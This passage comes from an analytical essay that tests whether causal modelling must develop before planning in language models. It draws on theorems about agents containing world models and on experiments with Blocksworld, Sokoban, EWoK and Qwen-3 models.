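The proof estimates probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a lever opens a door with some unknown probability. We ask the agent to pull it 100 times and let it commit, with its first action, to either the goal that the door opens at most 50 times or the goal that it opens more than 50 times. A competent agent commits to the likelier goal. We then repeat the test with other numbers in place of 50. If the agent switches goals at around 70, the probability is about 0.7.

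The formula gives more accurate estimates for agents that can handle longer goals. If $P$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.2, the error is at most 25 percentage points for goals with 11 sub-goals, 8 points for 101 and 2.5 points for 1,001. But Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent has to reach each goal with its next action, its choices provide no information about these probabilities, so even a perfect agent of this kind needs no model.

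This also limits what habit can do. A commuter who knows one route needs no map, but a set of habits good enough for every sequence of destinations would contain all the information in a map. The result doesn't require perfect performance on every goal, at least in small environments. Richens and colleagues trained agents in an artificial world with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's condition, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

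The theorem supports the first premise well, but it has limits. Richens and colleagues stress that it proves the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. It also assumes that the agent observes everything, whereas a language model receives only a text that describes part of a situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims a version without that assumption. Finally, the theorem concerns what an agent has learned by a given time, not the order in which it learned it. An agent that can reach long goals must have the model, but it could have acquired both together.

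### Causal structure and changed conditions

Richens and Everitt's own theorem concerns causal structure more directly. It applies to agents that keep making good decisions after something in their environment changes. In the kiosk and swimming pool example, suppose the pool's manager sees only ice cream sales and should call an extra lifeguard whenever the chance of a crowd is above 40 percent. On an ordinary day with low sales, the chance is 26 percent, so the manager shouldn't call. If the kiosk is closed for a random reason, the chance is 50 percent, so the manager should. A manager who gets both cases right, knowing only that the kiosk has closed, must have taken into account that low sales don't keep people away from the pool.

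Richens and Everitt prove a general version. Suppose an agent always makes the best decision after any such change to any variable, or any random mixture of changes, provided it knows what has changed. Then, except in finely balanced cases, we can use its decisions to recover the causal graph and the probabilities for everything that affects how well they turn out. The proof works by varying the mixture and recording where the best decision flips, since each flip gives information about the underlying probabilities. If the decisions are slightly worse than the best, the recovered model is slightly wrong and may miss weak causes.

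This result comes closer to what most people mean by causal modelling, but it doesn't cover planning. The theorem assumes that decisions never affect their surroundings, just as the manager's decision has no effect on the weather or the crowd. In planning, each choice changes the situation for the next one. Richens and Everitt expect that they could drop this assumption, which mainly simplifies their proofs, but they haven't proved that they can. The theorem also requires good decisions under a huge range of changes, a much higher standard than the language models in the planning experiments had to meet.

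### What a planner has to model

The two theorems together raise a problem for the second premise, because pursuing new goals requires less causal knowledge than coping with changed conditions. Suppose a switch turns on a fan and an indicator light at the same moment. To plan how to cool the room or turn on the light, an agent needs to know only that pressing the switch does both. It doesn't need to know whether the fan's circuit powers the light or the reverse, which matters only if someone cuts one of the wires. Richens and colleagues make this point with two abstract variables and conclude that different abilities may require different amounts of causal knowledge.

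Knowing what the switch does is still causal knowledge in Pearl's sense, because pressing it is an intervention. So the second premise holds if "causal modelling" means knowing the effects of one's own actions, but not if it means knowing how the parts of the world affect one another.

Even the effects of a language model's own actions can have little to do with the world. The immediate effect of writing a word is that the text now contains it, and planning requires predicting which continuations are then available. Choosing "an" because "accountant" will follow depends on the rules for English articles, not on what accountants do or why companies go bankrupt. Rhyming "Peru" depends on how words sound. A model could in principle do both well while representing very little about causes.

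Other plans do depend on the world. If a crime writer wants a character to die in chapter ten from something she drank in chapter nine, the writer has to know that certain substances are poisonous. An agent about to delete a file has to know which later steps will need it. Both plans require causal knowledge, and the agent's also requires an internal model of the current situation.

One could defend the second premise by calling any model of how text continues a causal model, but this would make the conjecture much less interesting. Every GPT-style model predicts how text continues from early in training, so causal modelling would come first by definition, and tests of whether a model has learned that bleach is dangerous would be irrelevant to the conjecture. The term "world model" is already loose enough to allow something similar. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*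 (2026) notes that researchers have used it for video generators and learned simulators, and that one can regard even a policy for choosing actions as containing a world model.

The smallest Qwen-3 models never chose "an" when it was needed, but Phi-1.5, a model of similar size, beat people on EWoK's questions about how objects move. The two families had very different training text, so this comparison is weak evidence that causal knowledge comes before planning. Even if the same order appeared within one family, the dependence that orthonormal proposed couldn't explain it, because knowing how objects move doesn't help a model choose "an".

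### Does the requirement have to come first?

The third premise is about learning, but a system doesn't have to learn everything that a task requires. In Blocksworld, for example, the prompt can state what each move does. The model has to understand and apply these rules, but it needs no prior knowledge of how blocks behave, and the same would be true of a game with invented rules. A language model that plans in writing can therefore get much of its causal model from its input.

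A model may also be able to use a component skill before it can pass a test of that skill. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, some composite tasks emerged before their components, although differences between the tests may partly explain this. Similarly, a model planning a character's escape might have the character avoid a poisonous drink, yet fail a direct question about what would happen if the character drank it, perhaps because the question is phrased in an unfamiliar way.

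Both abilities could also develop together, one subject at a time. Suppose a model learns how causes work in one of ten subjects, such as cooking or medicine, each month, and learns to plan in that subject a month later. After six months, it has causal knowledge of six subjects and can plan in five. If being good at an ability means having it in eight subjects, the model becomes good at causal modelling in month eight and at planning in month nine. This is the order that orthonormal predicted, but a researcher with a checkpoint every three months could easily miss the one-month gap.

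In this example, the model also starts planning about the first subject eight months before it learns how causes work in the last one. So causal modelling can come before planning within every subject without the two forming separate stages overall. If the planning test also includes articles and rhymes, which require almost no causal knowledge, planning could reach the pass mark before causal modelling does.

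There is some evidence that planning develops piecemeal. Hanna and Ameisen found incomplete planning mechanisms in models that often failed to choose "an", and even the model that reliably chose it did not plan the words leading up to a rhyme. The Sokoban agent uses a single representation both to predict and to plan. But neither study separately measured the system's skill at causal modelling, so we can't tell whether it grew at the same rate as planning.

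### The best case on each side

Causal modelling most plausibly has to come before planning when plans are long and about the real world. An agent that runs a chemistry project has to predict the effects of many actions, and its errors accumulate, so it needs fairly accurate causal knowledge before it can plan well. Richens and colleagues' theorem supports this, since it shows that an agent can't reach many long goals without encoding what its actions lead to. Next-token training is an independent reason to expect the same order, because causal knowledge helps predict a wide range of texts, while planning helps with fewer words and is harder to learn when the model can copy from the text it has already seen. Planning could therefore lag even where the model has all the causal knowledge it needs.

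The best argument that causal modelling need not come before planning is that a system can plan very well in a narrow area with a model of only that area. The Sokoban agent models pushes and walls, and Leela's network models chess. Neither needs the broad causal knowledge that tests like EWoK measure. Formal causal inference may even come after planning. OpenAI's o1-preview solved nearly all the ordinary Blocksworld problems, while o3-mini, a later reasoning model from the same company, still made many mistakes on Corr2Cause with the method described in the prompt. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models differ and the tests are not equally difficult, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model must master causal inference in general before it can plan.

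None of the studies behind these arguments measured both causal modelling and latent planning in the same checkpoints or series of models. Hanna and Ameisen measured planning at five sizes of Qwen-3 but didn't measure causal knowledge. The EWoK curve for Pythia-12B shows how the model's world knowledge changed during training, but no one measured planning at those checkpoints.

Running both kinds of test on the same checkpoints would show which ability develops first, but not whether one depends on the other. To test for dependence, researchers could pair each causal fact with a short planning problem that requires it, such as choosing a character's drink in chapter nine so that she survives to chapter ten. They would also need equally long planning problems that require no causal knowledge, such as preparing for a rhyme. If planning depends on causal knowledge, a model should rarely solve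 a problem that requires a causal fact before it knows that fact, and teaching it the fact should help with that problem but not with the rhyme.
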